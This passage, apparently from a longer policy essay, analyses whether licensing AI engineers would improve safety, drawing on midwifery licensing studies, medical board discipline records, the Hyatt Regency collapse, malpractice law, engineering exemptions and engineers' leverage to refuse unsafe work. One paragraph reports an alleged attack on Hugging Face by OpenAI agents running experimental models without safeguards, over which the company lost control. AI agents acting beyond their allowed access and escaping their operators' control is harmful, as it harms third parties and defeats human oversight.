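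Kiser used American births from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. In this case licensing gave mothers more choice, and home births rose by 20–30%. She found little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. The women who responded most were college-educated or had low-risk pregnancies, so they may have been in less danger than the mothers of 1900.

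Some of the most detailed evidence on customers comes from home improvement. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a platform where people hire workers online. The platform checked workers' licences and showed customers the results, but customers paid more attention to reviews, and some seemed to treat good reviews as a substitute for a licence. A separate survey of consumers confirmed that this was not limited to the platform.

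In their 2020 working paper, Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with different licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no higher ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again. Blair and Fisher, in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, analysed 21 million observations from an online marketplace for home services and found that service providers accepted a smaller share of customers' requests when the job required a licence.

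Customer ratings are a reasonable measure of whether a painter turned up on time and did a neat job, but a poor measure of safety, because a customer may give five stars to an electrician who has left dangerous wiring behind a wall. The platform studies show that stricter licences did not make customers happier, but they do not establish whether the licences prevented accidents.

### Which conditions AI engineering meets

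Licensing worked best for midwives because many had no training, their mistakes were often fatal, and a few simple precautions made a large difference. Mothers were also poor judges of safety. Richer women increasingly chose doctors, even though doctors' patients were more likely to die than those of trained midwives. In the later studies, practitioners usually had some training already, so there was less for stricter rules to improve.

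AI engineering meets the condition about severe harm, at least for systems that control important equipment or help to make medical decisions. But it does not clearly meet the condition about buyers, because most AI engineers work for companies that can set their own tests, read an applicant's code and watch a new employee for months. A frontier AI company probably knows far more about its engineers than a licensing board could learn from an exam, so Akerlof's argument gives it little reason to want them licensed.

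Like the buyer of a used car, a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool may be unable to judge its quality. If the hospital can't tell whether the developer tested the tool properly, good developers may lose business to careless ones. But the hospital is buying a product, often made by engineers it doesn't know, so it would usually learn more from an independent test of the tool than from a list of the engineers' licences.

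The better argument for licensing AI engineers is that their mistakes can harm strangers, and an employer in a hurry may ignore that harm. Studies that measure benefits by customers' ratings or willingness to pay would miss most of what a good AI licence achieved.

Truck drivers need a licence partly to protect other people on the road, whatever the drivers' employers want. Kleiner and Soltas describe the American version, which requires a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test. Getting one takes much less time than training as an electrician. The system works because examiners broadly agree on what safe driving looks like and can watch someone do it.

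AI examiners could agree on some rules, such as one against the basic errors behind the failed Covid-19 tools. That rule would be the closest match to the midwives' rules on cleanliness, because the errors are common and people already know how to avoid them. Some of the people who made the tools may also have had little training in medical research, which is another resemblance to the midwives.

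A useful licensing exam is harder to write for the most capable AI systems, because researchers have not agreed on how to test their safety. A board could still write one, but candidates would have to learn whatever the examiners believed, and the exam would keep people out as effectively as a useful one. Engineers at the leading companies are also highly trained already, so the effects of a general competence test would probably be closer to those of the later reforms than to those of the first midwifery laws.

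Even a useful licence might have less effect on AI than on childbirth. A midwife usually had sole responsibility for a birth, so better habits directly protected the mother. Many people build an AI system, and teaching them all to test it properly will not help if a manager decides to skip the tests.

It would also be hard to tell whether an AI licence was working. A state with 50,000 births a year could expect about 325 maternal deaths, and a 7% fall meant about 23 fewer. Anderson and colleagues could detect a change of this size because they had decades of records from many states. Suppose a licence halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe would rise from 67% to 82%. If none occurred, nobody could tell whether the licence had made the difference, so the board could still claim success and critics could still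 call it a cartel. Smaller failures, such as a medical tool that misses a disease, are common enough to count, so a board could measure its effect on those.

A long training requirement would be especially burdensome if AI engineers' careers are short. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a licence delays entry into an occupation by about 1.1 years. An engineer who expected only five years of work before AI systems took over would lose more than a fifth of that time. Only newcomers would face this delay if the law exempted engineers already in the field.

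The simpler midwifery laws suggest a less burdensome approach. A short compulsory course could cover the errors that reviewers already know how to recognise, and examiners could add to it as researchers agreed on more. It would exclude few competent people and need not delay anyone's career by a year. But because almost anyone competent could join, members would earn little extra, so the threat of expulsion would hardly deter someone who knew the rules and stood to gain by breaking them.

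## How professions discipline their own members

A valuable licence deters misconduct only if a member who breaks the rules stands a real chance of losing it. This chance is q in the deterrence condition, and the records of American licensing boards give some idea of its size.

### From complaint to penalty

In most American states, the board that admits people to a profession also disciplines them. A case usually begins with a complaint, which anyone may file. Boards rarely have the money to look for misconduct themselves, because most of their income comes from licence fees, which the practising members who run the boards have a reason to keep low.

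Many offences never lead to a complaint. To complain, a patient has to realise that the treatment was bad, know that the board exists and be willing to go through an investigation. People who buy prescriptions from a corrupt doctor don't want to report him. Many states require doctors to report dangerous colleagues, but most stay quiet out of loyalty.

A member of the profession reads each credible complaint and advises whether it describes improper practice. If it does, investigators interview witnesses and collect files, which they have the legal power to demand. A second professional, or a panel with a professional majority, then decides whether to continue the case. If it continues, the board's lawyer sends the accused either a private warning, which patients never see, or a formal charge.

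The lawyer and the accused usually try to agree on a penalty for the board to approve. A hearing is expensive for the board and embarrassing for the accused, so both have reasons to settle. The agreed statement of what happened therefore tends to be vague. If they can't agree, a panel of board members hears the evidence. In most states, the panel only has to find that misconduct is more likely than not. It can reprimand the offender, attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it. The offender may appeal to a state court, which can overturn the penalty but not increase it.

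Of every 100 complaints against American doctors, about 2 end in public discipline, perhaps 16 in a private letter and 82 in no action. Many of the 82 are presumably unfounded. More worryingly, medical boards often take no action against doctors whom someone else has already found at fault. A doctor who has paid out on ten malpractice claims has only a one-in-three chance of facing board discipline. More than half of the doctors disciplined by hospitals receive no penalty from a board.

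The law also prevents boards from disciplining some negligent members. Missouri's medical board may discipline a doctor for gross negligence or repeated negligence, but not for a single act of ordinary negligence. In 2005 the state's highest court considered an obstetrician's care of a patient in 1992. Wolff wrote in *Tendai v. Bd. of Reg. for Healing Arts* that the board had shown the doctor was negligent, but that there was no evidence of gross negligence. A board of AI engineers with the same rule could not punish a single act of ordinary negligence, even if it harmed many people.

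### Strict with applicants, lenient with members

The Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of licensing board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. Her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) concludes that boards protect members of their professions from competition and overlook unethical behaviour. Even boards that want to discipline someone often can't afford a proper investigation.

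Omar Mahmoud, an Arabic-speaking army veteran, had been a barber for over thirty years when he moved to Tennessee. Minding the Campus' *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025), which retells his story from a book, says that the state refused him an interpreter and that he twice failed its English-only exam. When he asked the barbers' board for help, one member suggested he might come back after taking the test eight more times. The board unanimously refused him a licence.

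In 2019 a three-member panel of a state medical board considered whether to restore the licence of a doctor with federal convictions for drug trafficking and health-care fraud. He had sold prescriptions for $300 in cash while on probation for an earlier drug case. One panel member, who was on his second day in the job and had received two hours of training, thought the doctor had "a good heart". Nobody told the panel about an earlier disciplinary case in North Carolina, although the records were public. The panel restored his licence with fewer restrictions than he had been under when he committed the crimes.

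These are two striking cases from different boards, but wider figures also suggest leniency. Between 2016 and 2020, the Tennessee medical board revoked the doctor's licence, temporarily or permanently, in only a third of its sexual misconduct cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that half of about 2,400 American doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct were still practising. Nationally, doctors who return to work after a moderate or severe penalty are over twenty times more likely to be disciplined than doctors with a clean record.

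Lenient penalties weaken deterrence as much as poor detection does. In the earlier example, with a premium of $50,000 a year, a body that caught and expelled half of all violators could deter violations worth up to $250,000 to the violator. If it caught half but expelled only a third of those, the limit would fall to about $83,000.

The law partly explains the contrast between entry and discipline. American law treats a licence as property, so a board must give notice, hold a hearing and prove its case before revoking one. A board can reject an applicant more easily, because the applicant has no licence to lose and a failed exam is easy to prove.

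A profession's self-interest explains its strict entry rules better than it explains its lenient discipline. Each expulsion leaves more customers for the remaining members, so a profession interested only in income would expel people readily, especially if they were damaging its reputation. Members may be lenient because they fear facing the next complaint, and they also seem to feel sorry for the accused. Doctors on medical boards often treat misconduct as an illness or a gap in training, and they have little experience of judging people who may be lying to them.

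*Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) studied all 1,790 American licensing boards and found that most give the profession a majority of the seats. Doctors dominate nearly all the medical boards. Sharma hopes that lay members would make discipline stricter. The only study to test this found no strong link between the share of lay members on a medical board and how often it disciplined doctors. But doctors had the majority on every board at the time, so her remedy remains largely untested. Britain has gone further and moved doctors' hearings to a separate tribunal.

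### How much medical boards differ

The consumer group Public Citizen regularly compares how often state medical boards take serious action. *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, gives the latest figures, for 2021 to 2023, and reports that the national rate has fallen.

| Board | Serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|
| Ohio | 1.82 |
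| Wisconsin | 1.49 |
| Illinois | 1.35 |
| South Carolina | 0.34 |
| Georgia | 0.24 |
| Indiana | 0.17 |

Ohio's medical board takes serious disciplinary action at nearly eleven times the rate of Indiana's. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* assumes that bad doctors are equally common everywhere, so it attributes the differences to the boards. That assumption is probably not exactly right, but it is hard to believe that serious misconduct is eleven times as common in Ohio. The differences also persist. Ohio and North Dakota were already near the top of an earlier ranking reported by The Hospitalist, and Georgia and Indiana were near the bottom. Robert Oshel, who co-wrote the ranking, blamed differences in enforcement, inadequate budgets and the dominance of doctors on boards.

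Suppose that 1 doctor in 100 does something each year that deserves serious action. Such a doctor's chance of receiving it would be about 18% in Ohio and 1.7% in Indiana. Even if every serious action meant expulsion, deterring a gain of $50,000 at a 10% discount rate would require a premium of about $27,000 a year in Ohio and $294,000 in Indiana. Indiana could get the same deterrence by matching Ohio's enforcement, and only the licence fee would rise.

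### The Hyatt Regency case

Engineers have sometimes been much stricter. Sharma bases her rule about the engineer's seal on the 1981 Hyatt Regency collapse, which killed 114 people. The civil engineers' society endorsed the rule, but it was the state that revoked the engineers' licences, because only the state had the power to do so.

The hotel's second-floor walkway hung directly below its fourth-floor walkway. In the original design, long steel rods ran down from the roof through both, and each walkway rested on the rods separately. The steel company had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods instead, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower one. The connections on the upper walkway now had to carry twice the load, as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and clung to the other's legs.

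The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports tests on copies of the connections and pieces of the wreckage. The connections had failed under less than a third of the load that the city's building code required them to withstand. Even with the rods in the original design, they would have had only about 60% of the required strength.

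In 1984, Missouri's licensing board for engineers brought a complaint against Daniel Duncan, who was in charge of the structural work, his supervisor Jack Gillum, and their firm. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days. According to Smith (1988) in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, the commission found that Duncan had been grossly negligent over the drawings and had assured the architects that the new arrangement was safe without doing the necessary calculations. It found Gillum responsible for Duncan's failings because he had sealed the drawings, and grossly negligent himself because he had sealed one of them without making sure that anyone had reviewed it. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's, and the appeal court upheld its decision.

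Duncan testified that he had meant the steel company to design the connections. By custom, engineers may delegate this work if they make that clear in the drawings. The commission found that Duncan's drawings indicated the opposite, and that in any case the structural engineer remains responsible for the strength of the connections.

The case could be proved because Gillum's seal was on the drawings, the broken connections were in a warehouse, and the building code specified how strong they should have been. The engineers disputed only five of the commission's 180 findings.

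The case is still imperfect evidence that self-discipline works. The engineers' board brought the complaint and chose the penalty, but in Missouri a separate commission decides whether there are grounds for discipline. The case also took almost seven years from the collapse to the appeal ruling.

The fear of losing a licence had not made the engineers careful either. Poor workmanship had already caused part of the hotel's atrium to collapse during construction, and the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium. Gillum promised that he "would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm checked only the steel in the roof, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

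### Custom as the standard of care

Victims can also sue a careless professional. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may decide that a whole industry has been careless. But Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that when the defendant is a doctor or lawyer, the jury may usually ask only whether the defendant departed from the customary practice of the profession. Other members of the profession normally have to testify about the custom, and a defendant may follow a minority school of thought. In many states, the case can't begin until a member of the profession has certified that it has merit.

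A profession therefore influences its own liability. Suppose a $20,000 test would catch a fault that has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a jury in an ordinary negligence case could easily find an engineer careless for skipping the test. But if hardly any AI engineers run it, skipping it is customary and the engineer is not liable for malpractice. Members can bring this about without conspiring, just by being slow to adopt expensive precautions. Choi accepts that professionals may also protect one another through a "conspiracy of silence".

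Sharma argues that the customary standard protects careful engineers. She expects lawsuits to surge once the public loses its enthusiasm for AI, and thinks juries will blame engineers for failures that care could not have prevented. She says that before courts deferred to custom, juries sometimes ignored even unanimous expert testimony. The standard also lets an engineer use a sound new method before most colleagues have accepted it.

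Choi's doubts about applying this standard to AI engineers are almost the opposite of those Sharma attributes to him. He sees disagreement among experts as a reason to defer to custom, because a jury then has no agreed standard of reasonable care to apply. He thinks courts should defer when the work requires judgement in an uncertain science, when even competent work sometimes causes serious harm, and when society can't do without the service.

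Choi thinks AI engineering probably meets the first two conditions. Engineers choose many of a model's settings by trial and error, without fully understanding why some work better than others. But he thinks they have fewer such choices than ordinary programmers, and that their results are easier to measure, so experts may eventually agree on common standards.

Choi's main doubt is whether society needs AI enough. He compares it to early aviation, which was plainly promising but not yet essential. Courts held aviation operators strictly liable, so they had to pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been. Choi would treat AI the same way for now. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence where experts had agreed on standards, and defer to custom where they had not. On Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, a reviewer of his article agrees about strict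 liability in the near term.

Choi wrote in 2024 that these systems were only beginning to come into common use. They are much more widespread now, though a service can be popular without being essential in the way that medical care is. Choi also raises a doubt that still applies, asking why the courts should trust the AI field to govern itself. Some of the most prominent people in AI have warned that it could threaten human existence, and many of them don't believe the field can govern itself.

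Choi and Sharma also disagree about what a licence would change. Sharma says that courts will not defer to AI engineers' customs unless the engineers are licensed and have to follow mandatory standards. Choi argues that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for that deference, because courts look at the nature of the work. If Choi is right, licensing would not guarantee engineers the legal protection that Sharma offers them in return for accepting discipline.

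Under strict liability, a profession could not reduce its liability by adopting lax customs. But careful engineers would have to pay as much as careless ones, and no rule about damages helps much when the harm is greater than the defendant can pay. One solution would be to hold the company strictly liable while a tribunal judged the engineer by professional standards. An engineer who followed a lax custom might then keep their licence, but the company would still have to compensate the victims.

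### What an AI tribunal would need

Suppose an AI system for reading scans misses tumours in patients at one hospital. The patients may never learn that software was involved, so a tribunal that waited for complaints might never hear of the case. The tribunal would need companies or hospitals to report such incidents. Sharma points to aviation, where professional associations encourage airlines and manufacturers to share information about safety problems.

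The tribunal would also need records, because a faulty model leaves no physical evidence and the company may have replaced it by the time anyone investigates. Somebody would have to keep the version in use at the time of the incident, a list of the data used to build it, the test results and the reasons for releasing it. Sharma suggests that standards could require engineers to document their decisions, as doctors keep notes of consultations.

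Most of this evidence would belong to the company. Even at the Hyatt, the government's investigators could at first only inspect, photograph and measure the wreckage. They needed court orders, and an agreement among the parties to the lawsuits, before they could weigh sections of the walkways or remove pieces for testing. A voluntary society such as the BCS could only ask an AI company for its records, and the company could reply that they were trade secrets. A tribunal would need the legal power to demand the records, as state licensing boards have, and probably a way to examine them in private.

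Someone would also have to sign for the whole system, as Sharma proposes. Gillum could have checked his firm's drawings before he sealed them, but the signatory for a large AI model would depend on many teams and could not personally check most of their work. The tribunal could reasonably ask whether the signatory had made sure that competent people checked it, the standard Gillum failed to meet for one of the drawings. If an executive without a licence made the final decision, the tribunal would have no power over that executive.

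The building code would be the hardest thing to replace. Choi notes that AI systems often do worse in real use than in testing, and that making a system more accurate can make it less fair or easier to attack, so the missed tumours would not prove that anyone had been careless. The tribunal could punish errors that the field already recognises, such as those in the Covid-19 tools, but gross negligence would be hard to prove where experts disagree about what careful work involves. If the tribunal went ahead anyway, it might punish unpopular methods, and peers who compete with the accused would be poor judges of those.

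Some of the findings against Duncan and Gillum were that they had told the owner and the architects they had checked things they had not. Those findings did not depend on the building code. An AI tribunal could likewise punish an engineer for reporting a safety test that nobody had run, even while researchers disagreed about which tests were worth running. To prove the report false, the tribunal would need the company's test logs and probably testimony from a colleague, who would usually work for the same company.

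## Whether employed AI engineers could refuse unsafe work

Most of the engineers who matter for AI safety work for frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models. They may lose their whole income if they refuse an order, unlike a self-employed surveyor, who can turn down one client and still have others. A professional body would therefore have to support engineers against their employers as well as discipline engineers. The history of American engineering is discouraging, because employers persuaded most states to exempt their engineers from licensing.

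### The industrial exemption

Wyoming passed the first state licensing law for engineers in 1907, to stop people from submitting inaccurate maps with their applications for irrigation permits. As similar laws spread, manufacturers began in about 1940 to ask for an exemption for their own employees rather than oppose the laws, and most states granted it. Under this industrial exemption, an engineer employed by a manufacturer can design its products without a licence.

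*A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) examined the licensing laws of all 50 states and found that 38 exempt manufacturing engineers, 32 exempt engineers at private utilities and 15 exempt people in research and development. In 1978, only about 30% of the roughly one million practising American engineers had a licence.

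Employers argued that a firm liable for its engineers' negligence would supervise them properly, so the public did not need the engineers to be licensed as well. William Bracken, writing for Florida's engineering board, explains that this led to a division of labour in which licences protect people who hire an engineer directly, while safety standards and product liability protect people who buy a manufactured product. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, also objected that a company working in several states would need several licences for the same engineer, with no benefit to the public.

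Sharma's single federal licence would remove the practical objection. The argument from liability is harder to apply to AI, because a company liable for a catastrophe could be unable to pay for the damage.

The professional engineers' society, NSPE, wants states to abolish licensing exemptions. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* says the manufacturer's liability did not protect the families of the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 crashes. But federal regulators had also approved the aircraft, and nobody can say whether licensed engineers would have stopped it.

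States have sometimes narrowed the exemption in response to disasters. After a gas pipeline explosion in Massachusetts killed one person and injured others in 2018, the state ended the exemption for engineering work done for gas companies. Swenty and Swenty report that federal accident investigators urged every other state to do the same for public utilities.

An engineer at OpenAI or Google is much more like a manufacturer's employee than a consultant. Like the Texas software licence, an AI licensing law with the usual exemption for such employees would cover freelancers but miss nearly everyone who trains a frontier model. Sharma's scheme avoids this by covering anyone who builds commercial AI products. AI companies would have good reason to ask for an exemption, and the events of the 1940s suggest that they might find this easier than opposing the law outright.

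### Who would need a licence

Sharma exempts research, arguing that a researcher is not serving the public, just as a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This comparison works well for universities, but at a frontier company a research model may become a product within a month, and it can do harm before anyone sells it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the agents ran on experimental models that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI leaves out or removes the safeguards that its public models have when it runs such experiments. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

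If the allegations are right, some of the people responsible could have claimed to be exempt researchers. Sharma mentions "research labs" without saying whether a company's own laboratory counts, so a board might still require those people to have a licence. It could also base the exemption on how dangerous the work is instead of whether the product is sold. A doctor needs permission to test a new drug on patients long before the drug reaches a pharmacy, and in the same way an engineer could need a licence to run a model that might break into other people's computers.

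The board would also have to decide how many of a model's builders need a licence. Hundreds of people may work on one model, along with AI agents that write code and run experiments. In engineering, 46 states let unlicensed people work directly for a licensed engineer. If the board adopted the same rule, the single signatory that Sharma proposes would be enough, and the AI agents would not need licences.

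But a company that needs only one signature can look for someone willing to give it. If 20 employees are eligible and each independently has a 5% chance of approving a model that most of them would reject, the chance that at least one will approve it is 64%. With 100 eligible employees, it is over 99%. The body could make this harder by requiring the company to show each new signatory the written reasons of anyone who had refused. Publicly traded American companies already have to disclose when an auditor resigns and whether the auditor had disagreed with them.

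Licensing everyone who works on a model would make a refusal harder to get around. But it would also bring tens of thousands of people under the board's control, including many who never make safety decisions, and so create a much larger barrier to entry.

Frontier companies also employ engineers outside the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where an American board could not forbid anyone to work. The board could require a licensed signature on any AI system sold in the United States, wherever it was built. Staff in London could then do work that their American colleagues had refused, but the company would still need a signature to sell the result in the United States. A model used only inside the company would not need a signature.

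Openly released models are a harder case because nobody can recall the copies after a company publishes them, so its engineers have to refuse before publication. Sharma's example of a profession that forbids Meta's engineers to publish a dangerous model would work this way. However, she exempts open-source communities, and foreign developers could publish similar models without asking an American board. Licensed engineers could refuse to build commercial products on an untested model, but they could not stop a criminal from using it at home.

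### Companies compared with rulers

A frontier AI company can promise to test each model thoroughly before release, but it may gain by breaking that promise when a rival is about to release something better. Rulers who dealt with medieval merchants had a similar commitment problem, and the merchants responded by threatening to stop trading. Engineers can try to solve the company's problem by threatening to stop work. If they did stop, the company would lose output and time in the race against its rivals, much as a ruler would have lost taxes.

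The loss depends on how many people withdraw and how easily the company can replace them. If 40% of the staff withdraw and new hires or AI can replace 80% of their output, the company loses 20% of 40%, or 8%, of its total output. The table gives the loss for other cases.

| Share of staff who withdraw | Loss if the company replaces 50% of their output | Loss if it replaces 80% | Loss if it replaces 95% |
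|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 45% | 18% | 4.5% |

Whether a loss of 8% is enough to deter the company depends on what it gains by going ahead. Suppose its staff produce work worth $50 million a week, and it would earn an extra $100 million by skipping the safety tests and releasing a model ten weeks early. If 40% of the staff withdraw for those ten weeks and the company can replace 80% of their output, it loses $40 million and still comes out $60 million ahead. If it can replace only half, it loses $100 million and breaks even.

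These figures rest on the unrealistic assumption that every engineer is equally productive. A few people may understand a system that everyone else depends on, and their absence could stop a disproportionate amount of work. The time available also matters, because a company can replace hardly anyone in a week but may replace most of its staff in a year.

A ruler facing a boycott had to find merchants who would still trade with him. A company whose engineers refuse unsafe work has more ways to replace them. It can offer bonuses to colleagues who stay, hire from outside, move the work to a foreign office or assign it to AI agents. A professional body could expel a member who took over the refused work, but that penalty would not work on AI agents, which hold no licence.

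Merchants who left Bruges for Aardenburg achieved their aim by harming Bruges, but engineers who slow down one AI company may let a less careful rival overtake it. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, announced that he was moving to Anthropic, days after news that another leading researcher, Noam Shazeer, was leaving Google. Fortune (2026) reported that the departures had raised doubts about whether Google could win the AI race. Such researchers are difficult to replace, so a threat to resign gives them influence over their employer. Their departure doesn't necessarily slow AI development as a whole, since they usually continue the work elsewhere. For the whole profession to back a refusal, members at every leading company would need to follow the same standard.

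### How much of the work still needs people

Engineers' leverage also depends on how much of their work AI can do. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve that code, and writing code is only one part of building a model, so the figure alone doesn't show that engineers are easy to replace.

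Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) cited a Google DeepMind figure that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

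In a hypothetical company with that figure, 100 engineers and their AI tools complete 1,000 code changes a week. AI makes 120 of the changes alone, and people help with the other 880, or about 9 each. If 40 engineers withdraw and the rest work as before, the company completes 648 changes, a fall of 35%. To limit the fall to 8%, each of the 60 who remain would have to handle about 13 changes, roughly 50% more than before. Better tools might make that possible, but probably not immediately.

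OpenAI's figures similarly suggest that AI can replace people at some tasks much better than at others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They do well at checking training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI says that people are "still central to AI development". Cost might not stop it from using more AI, since some researchers already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

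AI has so far been weakest at inventing methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training technique as good as a published human one they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. People who can invent such methods, or judge which experiments are worth running, would be the hardest to replace in a dispute.

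Their advantage may not last. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He was speaking in late November, weeks after the safety report had found no significant acceleration. The two statements can both be true, since AI can contribute a lot to the work without yet making overall progress faster.

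If AI and new hires could replace half of the lost output this year and 95% in a few years, a walkout by 40% of staff would reduce the company's output by 20% now and 2% later. Sharma accepts that creating a profession of AI engineers could take years. By the time its members were ready to refuse work together, the company might hardly need them to write code. It would still need them for as long as the law required approval from a licensed person, because an AI agent could not give it.

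### Three disputes at Google and OpenAI

In early 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, on the grounds that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

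The protesters won most of what they asked for, although they were only about one in twenty of Google's staff. They could not have reduced Google's output much, so the company was probably more worried about its reputation and about losing researchers who were hard to recruit. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its published promise not to work on weapons, which no body existed to enforce.

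OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in November 2023, but they used it to get their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated. The board had dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

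The OpenAI employees' threat to resign in November 2023 was credible because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs and OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff in a week. But the employees were defending their chief executive against the board whose job was to supervise him. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Engineers who can act together will not always act for safety, especially when their own wealth depends on the company's growth.

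The third dispute involved only three people, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

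The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company, and said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

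Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the company's policies allowed. None of the three had publicly refused an assignment, so the case does not directly test refusal, but it shows how easily a safety dispute can become a confidentiality dispute, in which the employer writes the rules and holds most of the evidence. A tribunal that could demand the messages might decide whether a responsible engineer would have sent them.

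### What the law protects, and what a licence would add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must let staff report such concerns anonymously within the company.

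The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people in the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. It also does not give anyone a right to refuse work. An engineer who told the attorney general about a dangerous model and then declined to continue training it would have clear protection only for the report.

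Other laws do protect refusals, but only in narrow circumstances. California forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to break a law or regulation, which doesn't help if the unsafe work is legal. British law protects employees who take appropriate steps to keep themselves or others from danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that this could cover a chef who said he had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. An AI engineer might struggle to show that the danger was imminent if a model was still months from release. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it too mainly protects reporting.

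Binding professional standards could extend these protections. If a federal board made it unlawful to release a model without certain tests, existing California law would protect an engineer who refused to skip them. But an ordinary safety regulation could provide the same protection without requiring engineers to be licensed.

A professional code may help protect engineers who refuse unsafe work, even when the work is legal. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), a doctor had objected to testing a drug high in saccharin. New Jersey's highest court held that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code of ethics can sometimes be the source of that policy. The doctor still lost, because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. The court added that a code designed only to serve the profession's interests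 would probably not be enough. AI engineers would therefore need precise rules, such as one against approving a model before specific tests are done, rather than a general promise to do no harm.

NiFhaolain and colleagues would protect their proposed AI Architects by statute, and compare them to solicitors employed by a company. They note that companies can currently ignore their own "ethical leads" or abolish the job, because the role has no legal basis. Dismissing an architect for doing the job properly could count as wrongful dismissal. But a company could give another reason for the dismissal, and an engineer who won in court might get money instead of the job back.

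Without good protection against dismissal, a licensed engineer could lose money whether they obey an unsafe order or refuse it. In the earlier example of a licence worth $30,000 a year, an engineer who broke a rule could expect to lose $150,000. An engineer who refused an unsafe order might be dismissed and lose $1 million in shares that the company had promised but not yet handed over. If the chance of dismissal is more than 15%, the engineer loses less on average by obeying.

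A licence would also make refusals more effective if every new hire needed one and had to follow the same standard, because the company could not replace the engineers who refused with less scrupulous ones. If this reduced the share of lost output that the company could replace from 80% to 50%, a walkout by 40% of the staff would reduce its output by 20% instead of 8%. Members would have the same extra leverage in a dispute about pay, and competition law would have to determine how far they could use it.

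The body could also compensate members who lost their jobs for refusing unsafe work. If 10,000 engineers each paid $1,000 a year into a fund, it could give ten dismissed members $1 million each every year, enough to make up for the lost shares in the example. The body would have to investigate each claim, because companies and engineers will often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. But it would not need to keep anyone out of the field, so a voluntary society could set up such a fund without waiting for a licensing law.

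## Whether a licence would favour established AI companies

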